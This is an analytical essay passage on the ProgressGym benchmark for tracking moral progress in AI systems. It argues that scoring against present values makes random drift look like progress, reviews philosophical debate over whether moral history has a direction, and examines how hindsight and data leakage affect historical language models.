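Qiu and colleagues tested two families of methods. A lifelong method trains the system on the current century's preferences in each round. An extrapolative method estimates what people will prefer in a later century and trains the system on that estimate. Both can use reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without building a separate model of what people like. DPO did better in 13 of 15 comparisons.

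The table gives the scores with DPO, for systems that build on their own previous version in each round. (For PG-Coevolve, the paper gives one score per method.)

| Method | PG-Follow (of 8) | PG-Predict (of 45) | PG-Coevolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.034 | 31.683 | 36.650 |
| Extrapolative, one century ahead | 6.947 | 31.328 | 36.538 |
| Extrapolative, two centuries ahead | 6.678 | 30.073 | 38.959 |

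The lifelong method, which makes no predictions, has the highest scores in the first two columns, including the one for the prediction task. The highest score for PG-Coevolve is in the last row.

Qiu and colleagues were surprised that looking one century ahead was never the best approach, and they take this as a hint of how complicated moral progress is. The method's arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation. For each pair of answers, the method records each century's preference as +1 or −1, then extends a straight line through the last two centuries to predict the next. If people preferred the first answer in both centuries, the prediction stays at +1. If they switched from −1 to +1, the prediction rises to +3, and the system trains on that pair three times. Because the prediction always has the same sign as the current preference, the method can never predict that people will change their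 minds. In effect, it follows the current century's preferences and gives extra weight to those that have just changed.

The two-century method fits a curve through three centuries, so it can predict a reversal, sometimes an implausible one. Suppose that people condoned a practice in the eighteenth century (−1) and condemned it in the nineteenth and twentieth (+1, +1). The formula in the paper's theorem then gives −1 for the twenty-first century and −5 for the twenty-second. The system would train five times over on condoning the practice again. This is a poor model of how abolition went, but Qiu and colleagues present these methods only as first attempts and call their results exploratory and far from conclusive.

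Some of the low scores have little to do with values. Repeated training can damage a model so badly that it no longer answers questions sensibly. When that happens, the round scores zero in PG-Follow and PG-Predict, and the whole run scores zero in PG-Coevolve. One extrapolative method got only 0.584 out of 8 on PG-Follow with reinforcement learning, which probably reflects broken models more than values. All the runs used the smaller, 8-billion-parameter models, and the table of results has no margins of error.

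The table's main omission is a baseline with constant present values. By the derivation above, the twenty-first-century historical model would get full marks on PG-Predict if someone entered it unchanged in every round. Nothing in the software seems to prevent this. According to PKU-Alignment's *Examinee*, a system starts by default as a copy of the model that represents people at the outset, but users can build an entry any way they like as long as it fits the interface. Qiu and colleagues provide the historical models for download.

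A standard present-day model would make an even more useful baseline, because it would show how much a system gains simply from being modern. Qiu and colleagues used an ordinary Llama 3 model as a control for their second set of historical models, but their table of benchmark results doesn't include it. If that model, with no historical training, scored above 31.683, the best result on PG-Predict, then using it unchanged would beat every method tested. A score well below that would be some evidence that the methods had learned something from the sequence of centuries.

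### Whether the benchmark is value-neutral

Qiu and colleagues write that they chose a "strictly value-neutral approach to moral progress", with no prior assumption about its direction. This is hard to reconcile with Definition E.2 in the paper's appendix, under which the answer to each question that counts toward a model's value vector is always the "progressively-inclined" one. Someone must have decided which answers those were, and the paper gives no criterion.

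The paper's wording may be worse than its practice. Elsewhere, the paper describes the chosen answer as the one that follows a rule or takes a concern seriously. One sample question, from the loyalty dimension, asks whether being a team player is more important than expressing oneself. The instructions for writing such questions suggest that agreeing is the answer that counts. If so, that answer is hardly progressive in the usual sense.

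A system scores well when its vector is similar to a century's, whichever answers that century's model gave, so a system earns no points from the coding alone. In PG-Follow, a system that gave every progressive answer for the thirteenth century would lose marks unless the thirteenth-century model gave them too.

But the choice of coding does change how similar two models appear. On a questionnaire with two yes-or-no questions, each its own dimension, one model might answer yes to both with a probability of 0.9, and another with a probability of 0.6. If both dimensions record the probability of "yes", the models' vectors are (0.9, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6), with a similarity of 1. If the second dimension records the probability of "no" instead, the vectors become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), and the similarity falls to about 0.89, even though the models' answers are the same. A system that agrees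 exactly with a century scores 1 under any coding, so the choice affects only partial credit. A useful check would be to see whether the ranking of methods stays the same under a different coding.

The larger departure from neutrality is in the scoring rule. In the slides for their conference talk, Qiu and colleagues say that the system's reward should be some measure of moral progress, and then add in brackets, "but what exactly?" PG-Predict's measure is closeness to later centuries. This takes the direction of progress from history rather than from a list of good values, but it still uses the twenty-first century much as Butterfield's Whig historians used their own time.

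The framework doesn't depend on that answer. Qiu and colleagues offer the three tasks as starting points and invite other researchers to add to them. According to PKU-Alignment's *Quickstart*, users can write their own scoring component and run it on the same historical models, so they can replace the formula and keep the data. The version that appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 still has the original formula. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the code's last update as 30 March 2025.

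### Limits that its makers acknowledge

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The texts are 99.94% English, so the benchmark covers the changing values of one part of the world. The mix of sources also varies from century to century, and their figures suggest that this could matter a lot. More than two-thirds of the text by length comes from a collection of legal documents that begins in 1710. The earliest centuries depend on Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, with a large collection of early English printed books added from 1473. Part of the difference between the fifteenth-century and nineteenth-century models may therefore come from comparing religious books with court papers. The two general libraries end in 2010 and 2011, so the twenty-first-century values that earn full marks probably come largely from legal writing.

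Qiu and colleagues suggest reweighting the texts and adding other languages, which might help with these problems, but they regard another limit as more fundamental. A method that learns from past data can continue a trend, such as a growing concern for fairness, but it is much less clear how it could produce a new moral concept. They think new concepts have been one of the main forces behind moral progress, and they suggest that AI systems might help develop them by doing moral philosophy.

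Even if a system developed a new moral idea, the benchmark would have trouble detecting it. Its 19 dimensions are the same in every century, and the researchers removed questions that depended on knowledge of a particular time. The idea could appear only as a little more or less of something the dimensions already measure, and on PG-Predict any resulting difference from the twenty-first century would lower the system's score.

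## Why random drift scores as progress when the present is the standard

If a benchmark scores each period's values by how close they are to those of the latest period, almost any history will look like progress, even one whose values drifted at random. A rising score is therefore no evidence that morality improved. Some philosophers argue that real moral history had a direction and that this direction is a sign of improvement, but they have to support this with something other than the rising score.

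### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose a single number describes how a society feels about some practice, such as eating meat, and changes by a random amount every decade. The changes are independent, average zero, and have a variance (average squared size) of *s*². The number then follows a random walk, with no tendency to move toward any particular level.

Let *X*ₜ be the number in decade *t*, and let *T* be the last decade in the data. The difference between *X*ₜ and the final value is the sum of the *T* − *t* steps between them. Squaring that sum gives the square of each step, plus products of pairs of different steps. The products average zero, so only the squares remain, and each of them averages *s*²:

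expected value of (*X*_T − *X*ₜ)² = *s*²(*T* − *t*).

When a society's values drift at random, their expected squared distance from present values is the step variance times the time remaining. Since the time remaining shrinks steadily, the society appears to approach present values at a steady rate.

If a society's opinion follows a random walk for 20 decades, with a variance of 1 per decade, its expected squared distance from the final value is 20 in decade 0, 10 in decade 10 and 1 in decade 19. A benchmark that starts at 100 and deducts five points per unit of squared distance would give the society expected scores of 0, 50 and 95. Yet nobody in decade 10 could have known which way opinion would go next. The early decades score badly only because they are further in time from where the walk happened to stop.

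A single walk can stray from this average. If the steps are normally distributed, one value is nearer to its final level at the halfway point than at the start about 65% of the time. For a set of 19 values that drift independently, the set as a whole is nearer about 98% of the time. ProgressGym's 19 dimensions are surely not independent, but a broad questionnaire still makes random drift look like progress more reliably.

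Drift can also look like accelerating progress. In ordinary distance, the square root of the figures above, the society starts about 4.5 units from its final value and is still about 3.2 away at the halfway point. It seems to cover 1.3 units in the first hundred years and 3.2 in the second.

### Turning the answer key around

The same series gives the opposite result if the first decade is the standard, because the expected squared distance from the first value, *s*²*t*, grows over time.

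| Decade | Squared distance from decade 20 | Mark by the last decade's key | Squared distance from decade 0 | Mark by the first decade's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 19 | 1 | 95 | 19 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

A historian living in decade 0 who could see the whole series and applied the same method to it would report two centuries of moral decline.

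Anyone who reports a rise in an endpoint score should therefore rescore the data with the earliest period as the standard and publish both results. This takes little work because the data already exist. If one curve mirrors the other, the rise shows only that values changed. The check also works on rankings of AI systems. If the centuries were put in reverse order, a system that held thirteenth-century values in every round would get full marks on PG-Predict.

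The reversal cannot distinguish drift from a real trend, since values that moved steadily in one direction would also produce mirror-image curves. A better test compares every pair of periods, without treating any period as the standard. The squared distance between periods ten decades apart should be about ten times that between neighbouring decades under drift, and about a hundred times under a steady trend with little noise.

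### How the past would mark the present

Someone from a few centuries ago, judging us by the reversed key, might be appalled that we seldom see our second cousins but follow the lives of celebrities we have never met. They might also ask why we leave insults to lawyers instead of defending our own honour. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky describes a common objection, roughly that future generations will judge us as harshly as we judge the past, but that all of this is just random change.

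One answer is to distinguish changes that benefit people whom society used to treat badly from changes in what people happen to value. Nearly everyone in history could have agreed that a particular slave would be better off free, supposing that freeing that person made nobody else worse off. No comparable judgment settles how often to visit one's cousins, or how to balance pride with humility or honesty with tact, so values of this second kind may simply drift.

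However, the distinction depends heavily on the condition that nobody else is made worse off. Slaveholders saw the end of unpaid labour as a loss, and in the American South many white people who owned no slaves valued the rank that slavery gave them. Both groups could admit that freedom was good for the slave and still defend slavery. The distinction therefore does not prove that abolition was progress, but it does suggest that some moral changes are more than shifts in taste, and that a benchmark that averages over all values will mix the two kinds.

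### Huemer's case that values did not drift

*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) argues that the direction of moral history is evidence for moral realism. Huemer calls this direction liberal, in the broad sense that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. Slavery was once acceptable in many societies and is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are today. Huemer describes similar shifts on war, murder, torture, execution, women's suffrage, racial segregation and colonial rule, and finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

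Part of this is true of any history. Every value that changed between two dates moved from where it started to where it ended, so the changes all lead to present values. Huemer's better evidence is that those present values make sense as a whole. He contrasts liberalism with an invented creed called "schliberalism", which holds that fetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that breaking promises is permissible. Drift on many separate issues would tend to leave a society with such a jumble. Huemer argues that attitudes on many issues instead moved toward one coherent outlook, and kept moving that way for centuries in nearly every society.

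If Huemer's nine issues had been independent and each equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine ending on the liberal side would be 1 in 512. But the issues are not independent, because opponents of racial segregation drew on the arguments against slavery, and countries copied one another's constitutions. If the nine issues amount to only three separate ones, the chance rises to 1 in 8. Illiberal outlooks can also be coherent, such as that of a society in which wives obey husbands, subjects obey kings and everyone obeys God. Huemer makes a fair case against pure drift, but an outlook can be coherent without being right.

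His explanation of how truth could change a society's norms assumes that people have only a limited ability to recognise moral truths by thinking about them, and that culture, emotion and self-interest usually get in the way. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They rarely get far from the norms they grew up with. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but opposed tolerating atheists. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold influential positions, so they shift the norm a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

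If influential reformers are usually closer to the truth, their influence would produce a slow, steady trend without anyone seeing very far ahead. That assumption is the weak point, because eloquent and well-placed people have also led societies into new wrongs, and the same mechanism would spread those just as well.

### Colonies, neckties and wealth

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Huemer with a dialogue, *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015). One character, Berenice, points out that the West did very little colonising before about 1450 and a great deal of it for centuries afterwards. She suggests that if Huemer had lived in 1750, he would have concluded that history tends toward colonialism and that colonialism is therefore right. By 1750 that trend had lasted about three hundred years, compared with about two hundred so far for the wave of abolitions that Huemer cites.

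Huemer has a partial reply. Admiration for conquerors was already ancient in 1450, so the spread of colonies may owe more to ships and guns than to a change in values. Also, not everyone under colonial rule came to approve of it. Still, the example shows that a long trend in one direction proves little, because an observer in the middle of it can't tell whether it will reverse.

Berenice's other example, clothing, is harder for Huemer to answer. Powerful men in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear neckties, and practically every item of clothing has become plainer since Louis XIV. The change affects many garments, fits a single style, has lasted for centuries and has spread around the world, so it has all three features that Huemer uses to rule out a random walk. Yet nobody concludes that plain clothes are objectively correct. The dialogue suggests instead that clothes became plainer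 because industry made ornate clothing cheap, so it no longer showed that the wearer was rich.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks wealth also explains the moral trend. His *Testing Moral Progress* reports that one of the two main factors on which countries' values differ rises with average income. Richer countries have more of it, countries gain more as they get richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in the factor. Huemer had argued that it would be a strange coincidence if separate causes had pushed so many issues the same way at once, but a single cause would explain the shared direction without a coincidence.

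Huemer considers whether prosperity could make people liberal, but only as the effect of a gene. He objects that past aristocrats were rich and secure but typically not liberal. Hanson replies that the effect need not be genetic, and that what is true of rich societies is often untrue of rich people within a society. For example, rich people save more than their neighbours, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. Illiberal aristocrats are therefore weak evidence against the claim that prosperity makes societies liberal.

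In the dialogue, Berenice suggests one way wealth could do this. Many moral choices are between a principle and a temptation, and people with fewer temptations find it easier to look principled. She notes that the American states that defended slavery were those where cotton would grow. She also predicts that people will start to respect animals soon after somebody invents a good vat-grown burger. If she is right, forecasting moral opinion largely means forecasting prices and technology.

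Hanson proposes three tests of whether societies have been learning moral truths, assuming that they learn rationally:

1. Moral beliefs should change fastest when people are getting the most relevant information. If change has sped up lately, people should also have had much more relevant experience or done much more thinking.
2. People who know what others believe should learn from them, so moral learning should be worldwide. It cannot explain much of the difference between countries at a given time.
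3. Rational learning should make people's estimates follow a random walk. Huemer's steady trend counts against it.

The third test seems counterintuitive at first. A perfect reasoner can't predict which way they will next change their mind, because someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will probably make slavery seem worse should already think worse of it today. Their beliefs get more accurate on average, even though each change looks random beforehand. Views that follow a random walk can therefore be improving, and a trend doesn't guarantee improvement.

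Huemer can answer the third test, because the people in his account are biased and slow to follow the evidence, so he would expect a steady trend. The second test is harder for him to answer, because if everyone has been learning the same truths, it is puzzling that countries still differ so much and that the differences follow income. Hanson even doubts that there has been any convergence, since it is not obvious that societies disagree less now than they did thousands of years ago.

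Wealth seems clearly the better explanation for the differences between countries, but the change could still have been an improvement. Wealth might make people say whatever is convenient in a rich society, or it might free them to act on a concern for others that poverty had suppressed. Berenice ends up close to the second view. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that people may come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with reasoning. Anyone who takes agreement as a sign of truth therefore needs separate evidence that it came about for the right reasons.

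### Schwitzgebel's outline of an empirical test

Better data could at least settle whether values have a direction. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel outlines how to find out. He imagines 26 values, each of which a culture can hold at any strength from −1 to +1. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these strengths change without any overall direction. On the Arc of History Theory, each value has a best setting, and cultures tend to move toward it slowly and with setbacks. If the best setting for racial equality were +0.8, a culture might move from −0.6 to −0.4, then −0.1, back to −0.2, and on to +0.2.

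Schwitzgebel would survey many cultures over centuries or millennia and look for three signs:

- **Convergence.** Cultures that start in different places end up near the same "magnetic" value.
- **Direction.** Most changes on a given issue go the same way.
- **Resistance to reversal.** Once a culture has accepted something like democratic representation, it seldom gives it up for long.

The most telling evidence for a magnetic value would come from cultures on both sides of it. Suppose that a pull toward +0.8 closes a tenth of the remaining gap each decade. A culture at −0.6 would reach about +0.3 after a century and +0.6 after two, while a culture at +1 would sink to about +0.87 in the first century. Drift would not make the first rise and the second fall toward the same number. (Testers would have to allow for the ends of the scale, since a culture at +1 has nowhere to go but down.)

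One reader of the outline pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which a move in one direction makes another in that direction more likely, would look like an arc even though chance had picked its direction. Schwitzgebel agrees, which is why he would rather compare separate cultures than study one. Hanson's *Beware Moral Fashion* describes a similar pattern, in which a spreading fashion looks for a while like a lasting improvement, and then another replaces it with no net gain. If momentum alone explained the arc, separate cultures should move in different directions.

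| Finding | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures converge and rarely turn back | Some common pull | Whether the pull comes from truth, wealth, power or something else |
| Each culture has long trends, but they go different ways | Drift with momentum | Whether some cultures got better by luck |
| Cultures converge only after contact | Copying or conquest | Whether people copied for good reasons |
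| Values rise and fall with income | Hanson's explanation | Whether wealth improves moral judgement |

Schwitzgebel says such a survey would be difficult to do well. Separate cultures are especially hard to find in the last two centuries, when Huemer's trend is strongest, because trade and empire had connected most of the world by then.

Even the first finding would not establish moral progress. Soon after publishing the outline, Schwitzgebel added a suggestion from François Kammerer that history might have an arc because capitalist societies come to dominate the others, and such an arc need not be moral. Any advantage in war or trade could pull societies in one direction in the same way. Calling the result better requires a moral argument, and the usual complaint is that such arguments just measure the past by present standards.

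### Whether judging by present standards is circular

Hanno Sauer, lead author of the survey of moral progress discussed earlier, takes up this complaint in *Moral Teleology* (2023), where he argues that social change is biased toward moral improvement. Unlike Huemer, he does not believe in independent moral facts. He relies on cultural evolution, in which people copy, join or move to societies that treat them better. One of his examples is medieval Magdeburg, whose law stopped holding a man responsible for a murder that his son had committed. More than 80 other cities copied its laws and institutions.

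Sauer considers two charges against views like his. The first is that they are circular, because if we judge the past by our own standards, we will rank ourselves above it. The second is that they are smug, because someone who believes history has a direction seems to say both that we are superior and that we were bound to be.

His first reply is that people also judge past science and technology by present standards, and could hardly use any others. This comparison is of limited help because a doctor from 1800 who distrusted modern medicine could still count how many patients lived, while moral disputes often lack a test that both sides would accept. Where such a test exists, the person defending the present can appeal to it instead of to present standards in general.

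Sauer's second reply is better. He asks readers to imagine chess players who wake up one morning as poker players and look down on chess. Their preference would be arbitrary, because it came only from an overnight accident. He thinks moral change is more like a society of chess players in which the game suits some people and fails many others. Some players protest and ask for rules more like poker's. The new rules work for more people, neighbouring societies copy them, and only a minority want to go back. The later standards grew out of experience with the earlier ones, so the comparison between them is not symmetrical.

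However, values that grow out of earlier ones aren't necessarily progress, since each step of a random walk also starts from the last position. The important part of Sauer's story is that the players found faults in chess that they could recognise while they were still playing it. When people change their values for a reason like that, a defender of the change can point to the faults without appealing to present values. Endpoint scoring ignores why people changed their values and measures only how far apart the two sets are.

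Sauer can also answer part of the charge of smugness, since he does not think progress is guaranteed or has an end state, and he allows for periods of decline.

The verdict on slavery can meet the stricter demand because the reasons for it don't depend on what people think in the twenty-first century. Slavery caused enormous suffering and gave some people almost total power over others, and its defenders relied on false claims about enslaved people. A person in 1800 could have checked much of this, and campaigners against the slave trade did.

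Huemer adds that liberal beliefs often go against the biases one would expect from culture and evolution, such as the belief that one's own group matters more than others. That is a good reason to take the early abolitionists seriously, since many of their fellow citizens profited from slavery. It applies less to people today, who lose nothing by condemning slavery. Huemer compares such a person to someone who believes the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because geologists say so. In both cases the belief is only as good as the process that produced it, and Huemer and Hanson disagree about how good that process is for morality in general. In the case of slavery, however, one can examine the reasons directly.

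Benchmark designers could ask whether they can defend each label without mentioning its date. They could defend the label on slavery this way, but for how often to visit second cousins, they might find only that customs had changed. Under endpoint scoring, a system loses as many marks for being one unit away from the present on visiting cousins as for being one unit away on slavery.

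## How hindsight enters the questions, the texts and the models

Hindsight can affect a benchmark even if it doesn't score every century against present values. Its makers know which moral changes happened, and most of the models they use were trained on text that describes those changes. This knowledge can affect which questions the benchmark includes, what the old texts look like when a model receives them, and how the historical models answer.

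### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) measured hindsight bias by giving students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know. One described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

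Students who got no ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, while those who were told, correctly, that the British had won gave them 57%. Falsely telling students that the Gurkhas had won raised the Gurkhas' estimated chances from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff used four events, and in all 24 comparisons, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

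Some of that rise could be reasonable, since learning that the British won tells someone something about such wars. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students who knew an ending guessed how people without one had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8 points, so telling people to ignore the outcome made little difference.

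The groups were small, often about 20 students each, and attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts. Two failed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the third, a 2021 study with 890 participants, found the bias again when it repeated the experiment that matters most here, in which people who know how things turned out try to ignore it.

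The endings also changed which facts the students thought had mattered. According to the account, the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.3 for those given no ending. Butterfield accused Whig historians of picking out whatever pointed toward the present. Fischhoff's students did something similar in half an hour, with no known political loyalty to either side.

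### Choosing issues that are known to have changed

Anyone listing moral questions to test foresight would probably start with slavery and votes for women, which come to mind because the answers changed. A question on which opinion has not changed, such as whether adults should support their aged parents, hardly seems like a historical question. People also tend to forget reforms that one generation adopted and a later one undid.

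Suppose a benchmark gives a system American texts up to 1880 and asks how opinion will have moved by 1930 on each of 20 issues. The possible answers are toward the view most people hold today, away from it, or neither. In this imaginary record, opinion moved toward today's view on 8 issues, reversed and moved away from it on 4, and stayed still on 8. (Reversals did happen in that period. Southern states built up racial segregation, many states passed laws for sterilising people they judged unfit, and the country banned alcohol.)

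Three systems take the test. The first always predicts change toward today's view, and the second always predicts no change. The third has some skill and correctly predicts 6 of the 8 movers, 3 of the 4 reversals and 6 of the 8 issues that did not change.

| System | Score on the 8 movers | Score on all 20 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts change toward today's view | 100% | 40% |
| Always predicts no change | 0% | 40% |
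| Has some skill | 75% | 75% |

If the designers use only the 8 movers, the first system gets a perfect score without reading the texts and beats the only system that learned anything from them. Adding just three of the other 12 issues, no matter which, would lower the first system's score to 8 out of 11, or 73%.

Designers could avoid the problem by taking their questions from the earlier period, for instance by listing every moral question that a legislature debated in 1880 before looking up what happened to any of them. For Britain, the list would include whether a widower may marry his dead wife's sister, a question that Parliament debated for decades and that few people would think of now.

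Modern models can also bias the choice of test items. To test whether information about events after their cutoff dates had leaked into historical models, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. They dropped those whose descriptions gave away a year, then kept only the 1,744 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could date and describe correctly. They acknowledge that this last step biases the test towards such events.

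ProgressGym's selection probably errs the other way. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 to help restrict the moral questions to "timeless" ones, which people could have discussed at any point in the past thousand years. This sensibly avoids asking a medieval model about elections or vaccines. But questions that make sense in every century may also be the ones on which opinion changed least, which could partly explain why some of the benchmark's moral dimensions look so stable.

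### Old texts in modern English

Before training any historical model on ProgressGym's texts, Qiu and colleagues split the texts into chunks and used Mistral-7B, a small language model they chose because of their budget, to edit each one. They instructed it to correct scanning errors, remove modern editors' notes, stay as close as possible to the original, and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English.

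Removing editors' notes takes some hindsight out of the texts, but translating them into modern English can add more. One of the published samples, from a 1491 book about caring for the dying, begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die". The wording is modern, and "lucky" may be a misreading of an older word for "likely", since the passage seems to concern people about to die. A mistake like this is harmless for a study of values, but other word choices would matter more. The King James Bible of 1611 often has "servant" where modern translations have "slave", and a model that updates such words in thousands of sermons and household manuals could change how a whole century seems to have thought about bondage.

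Some of the changes happened long before Mistral-7B. Another sample, dated 1269, tells how Saint Francis searched for the Lady Poverty, but its English is centuries newer. It must come from a much later translator, whose choices then count as thirteenth-century text. Dating the texts can also introduce errors. When a catalogue gave only a range of years, Qiu and colleagues used the midpoint, so a book dated 1650–1740 would count as 1695 and help train the seventeenth-century model, even if it was from 1740.

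Qiu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate a sample of the texts from 0 to 1 on religion, democracy, liberalism, expectation of progress and avoidance of uncertainty, and then trained a statistical model to extend the ratings to the whole collection. The resulting ratings for religion peak in the sixteenth century and fall sharply after the seventeenth. This fits the usual history of the Reformation and the Enlightenment, but it is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because GPT-4 was trained on accounts of that history. For liberalism in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, the statistical model reproduced GPT-4's ratings less well than guessing the same value for every text would have. The ratings describe the texts and don't enter the benchmark's scores, so they do less damage than the translations.

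### Historical models that have read the present

The historical models all started as Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on some 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly all of them recent. ProgressGym's texts for all nine centuries total roughly 10 billion tokens. Later training can change a model's behaviour far more than its share of the data would suggest, so the thirteenth-century model differs from Llama 3 in more than style. But this training didn't remove what Llama 3 had already learned.

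Traces of hindsight show in the thirteenth-century model's answer about God and the king, which continues, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". This reads like a modern encyclopedia, since a medieval cleric would hardly have described the divine appointment of kings as something people in many monarchies often believe. The recent examples used to train the models to answer questions could also pass on a present-day way of discussing things, despite GPT-4's screening.

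The effect on an answer key could be large. Suppose that 90% of people in some century accepted a practice that nobody accepts now, and that the model's answers blend that century's view equally with the present one. The model would accept the practice 45% of the time, and the benchmark would record the century as narrowly opposed to it. A system with present-day values would then look much closer to that century than it is. Nobody knows the proportions of the blend, and they must vary from question to question. Qiu and colleagues found that their models reflect historical values only to a limited extent, as one would expect if present values make up a substantial share of the blend.

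### Graders who know the ending

ProgressGym compares answers with a formula, so it needs no grader. Other tests could ask a system for an argument or a forecast in its own words, which a person or a modern model would then have to grade. Fischhoff's result about the officers' caution suggests that a grader who knows slavery ended will tend to find an early argument against it perceptive and relevant, and may give less credit to an equally careful argument for a change that never happened.

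Graders also influence a historical model during training. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model they trained only on English text from before 1931. They first taught it to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and other reference works of the time, then improved it using Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgments of its answers. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on the judge's five-point scale. A smaller version spoke in listicles after this process. Levine and colleagues say that such training inevitably makes the model anachronistic, and they hope to use historical models as the judges in future.

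### Models trained only on text up to a cutoff year

The most thorough way to keep hindsight out of a model is to train it from scratch without present-day text. Several groups have done this for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B in their History LLMs project, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, and Kocur (2026) did the same for Polish in *Wieszcz-XIX*.

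| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Later material found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | Not in Luo and colleagues' test |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 | Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War, the division of Germany |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | The founding of Czechoslovakia and of the International Labour Organization |
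| Wieszcz-XIX | Up to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | End of 1918 | Translations and other later text, 0.04–0.38% of the total |

The cutoffs clearly have an effect. Luo and colleagues measured how poorly a model predicts the description of an event, using the number of bits it needs to encode each byte of the text. For the historical models, this number starts to rise around the cutoff and stays higher afterwards, while for an ordinary Llama model it is roughly flat across the decades. Kocur found a similar pattern with single words. His largest model needs about 3.1 more bits per byte for vocabulary from after 1918 than for vocabulary of the period, and modern Polish models don't have this gap.

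Averages like these can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models about the 1,744 events. The better of TypewriterLM's two conversational versions for recalling dates gave correct details beyond the question for 0.6% of events after its cutoff, or about 7 out of 1,168. The conversational version of talkie did so for 0.9%, about 9 out of 1,025. These figures are probably too low as estimates of leakage, because a model can only reveal what it can recall. TypewriterLM managed correct details for just 20.3% of the events before 1913, which it was supposed to have read about. If it is equally forgetful about leaked events, the true number would be nearer 35 than 7, or about 3%. (The test could also err in the other direction, since a lucky guess counts as a leak.)

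Some leaks come from misleading dates in library catalogues. For a journal or an annual report, the catalogue may give the year the series began. TypewriterLM's knowledge of Czechoslovakia apparently came from a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version, with the same 1913 cutoff, generated a statement that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives, which the catalogue dates to 1789. They had not found the source of the leak about the International Labour Organization.

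Searching for modern words is not a reliable way to find modern text in a historical corpus. Some matches are false alarms. Kocur had to drop "stalin" from the list of search terms because it was a surname in the press of 1914. A scanning error had turned the year 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia, and a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953. Modern text can also be missed, as were 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s, because the library that supplied them classifies works by literary period rather than translation date. Levine and colleagues found that the newest software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software doesn't, but it makes so many errors that a model trained on its output gets only 30% of the performance it would get from human-transcribed text with the same amount of computing.

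Luo and colleagues point out that leaked values are much harder to find than leaked facts. Nobody in 1913 could have known about an act of 1964, so if a 1913 model describes it, later text must have leaked into the training data. But some people in 1913 already opposed segregation. If the model's answer opposes it too, a tester can't tell from the answer alone whether that opinion came from those people or from a misfiled 1960s volume. Testing whether the model condemns segregation more often than people did in 1913 requires independent evidence of their views, but the model was supposed to provide that evidence.

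The method also cannot reach most of the centuries that ProgressGym covers, because too little text survives. Kocur cites a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. ProgressGym's early English printed books contain about 7 billion characters, or somewhat under 2 billion tokens, which by this rule would support a model of around 90 million parameters. Such a model would be about a ninetieth the size of ProgressGym's smaller models and would have to cover several centuries at once. For the Middle Ages, starting from a modern model may be the only way to get a historical model that can answer questions at all.

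Someone could put ProgressGym's questions to both its nineteenth-century Llama 3 and TypewriterLM, or a version of TypewriterLM with an earlier cutoff, and compare the answers. If the Llama model's answers were consistently closer to present-day views, that would give a rough idea of how much its earlier training on modern text matters. Differences in the source texts would complicate the comparison, since ProgressGym relies heavily on legal documents and TypewriterLM on library books.

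### Whose opinions the texts preserve

A model with a perfect cutoff would still represent only the people whose writing survives. The Ranke-4B project invites readers to imagine interviewing "thousands of educated individuals from 1913", according to a passage quoted in the online discussion *On what data is it trained?*. The description is fair, but it leaves out most of the people alive in 1913. Books from Harvard's library make up nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text. Kocur's corpus lacks the Polish National Library's press holdings, which he considers the best of the period, because he couldn't download them when he built it.

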